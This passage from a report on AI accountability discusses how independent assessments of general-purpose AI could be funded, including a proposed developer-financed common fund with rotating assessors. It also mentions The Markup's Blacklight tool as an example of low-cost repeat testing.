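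Maintaining records and repeating tests takes steady funding, which is harder to raise than money for a first investigation. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, say that philanthropy has helped but is unpredictable and too small. They propose that leading developers pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies at the time. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so none would depend on pleasing one client. Assessors would also have to rotate between companies.

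Paying auditors from a fund that the companies contribute to would remove the most direct conflict of interest. The companies could still stop contributing if they disliked the results, unless a law required them to pay, and a newsroom would have trouble taking their money even indirectly. For uninvited auditors, making repeat tests cheap may be more realistic. The Markup built Blacklight, a tool that runs privacy tests on any website, and ProPublica later used it to show that online pharmacies selling abortion pills were sharing sensitive data with Google and others.
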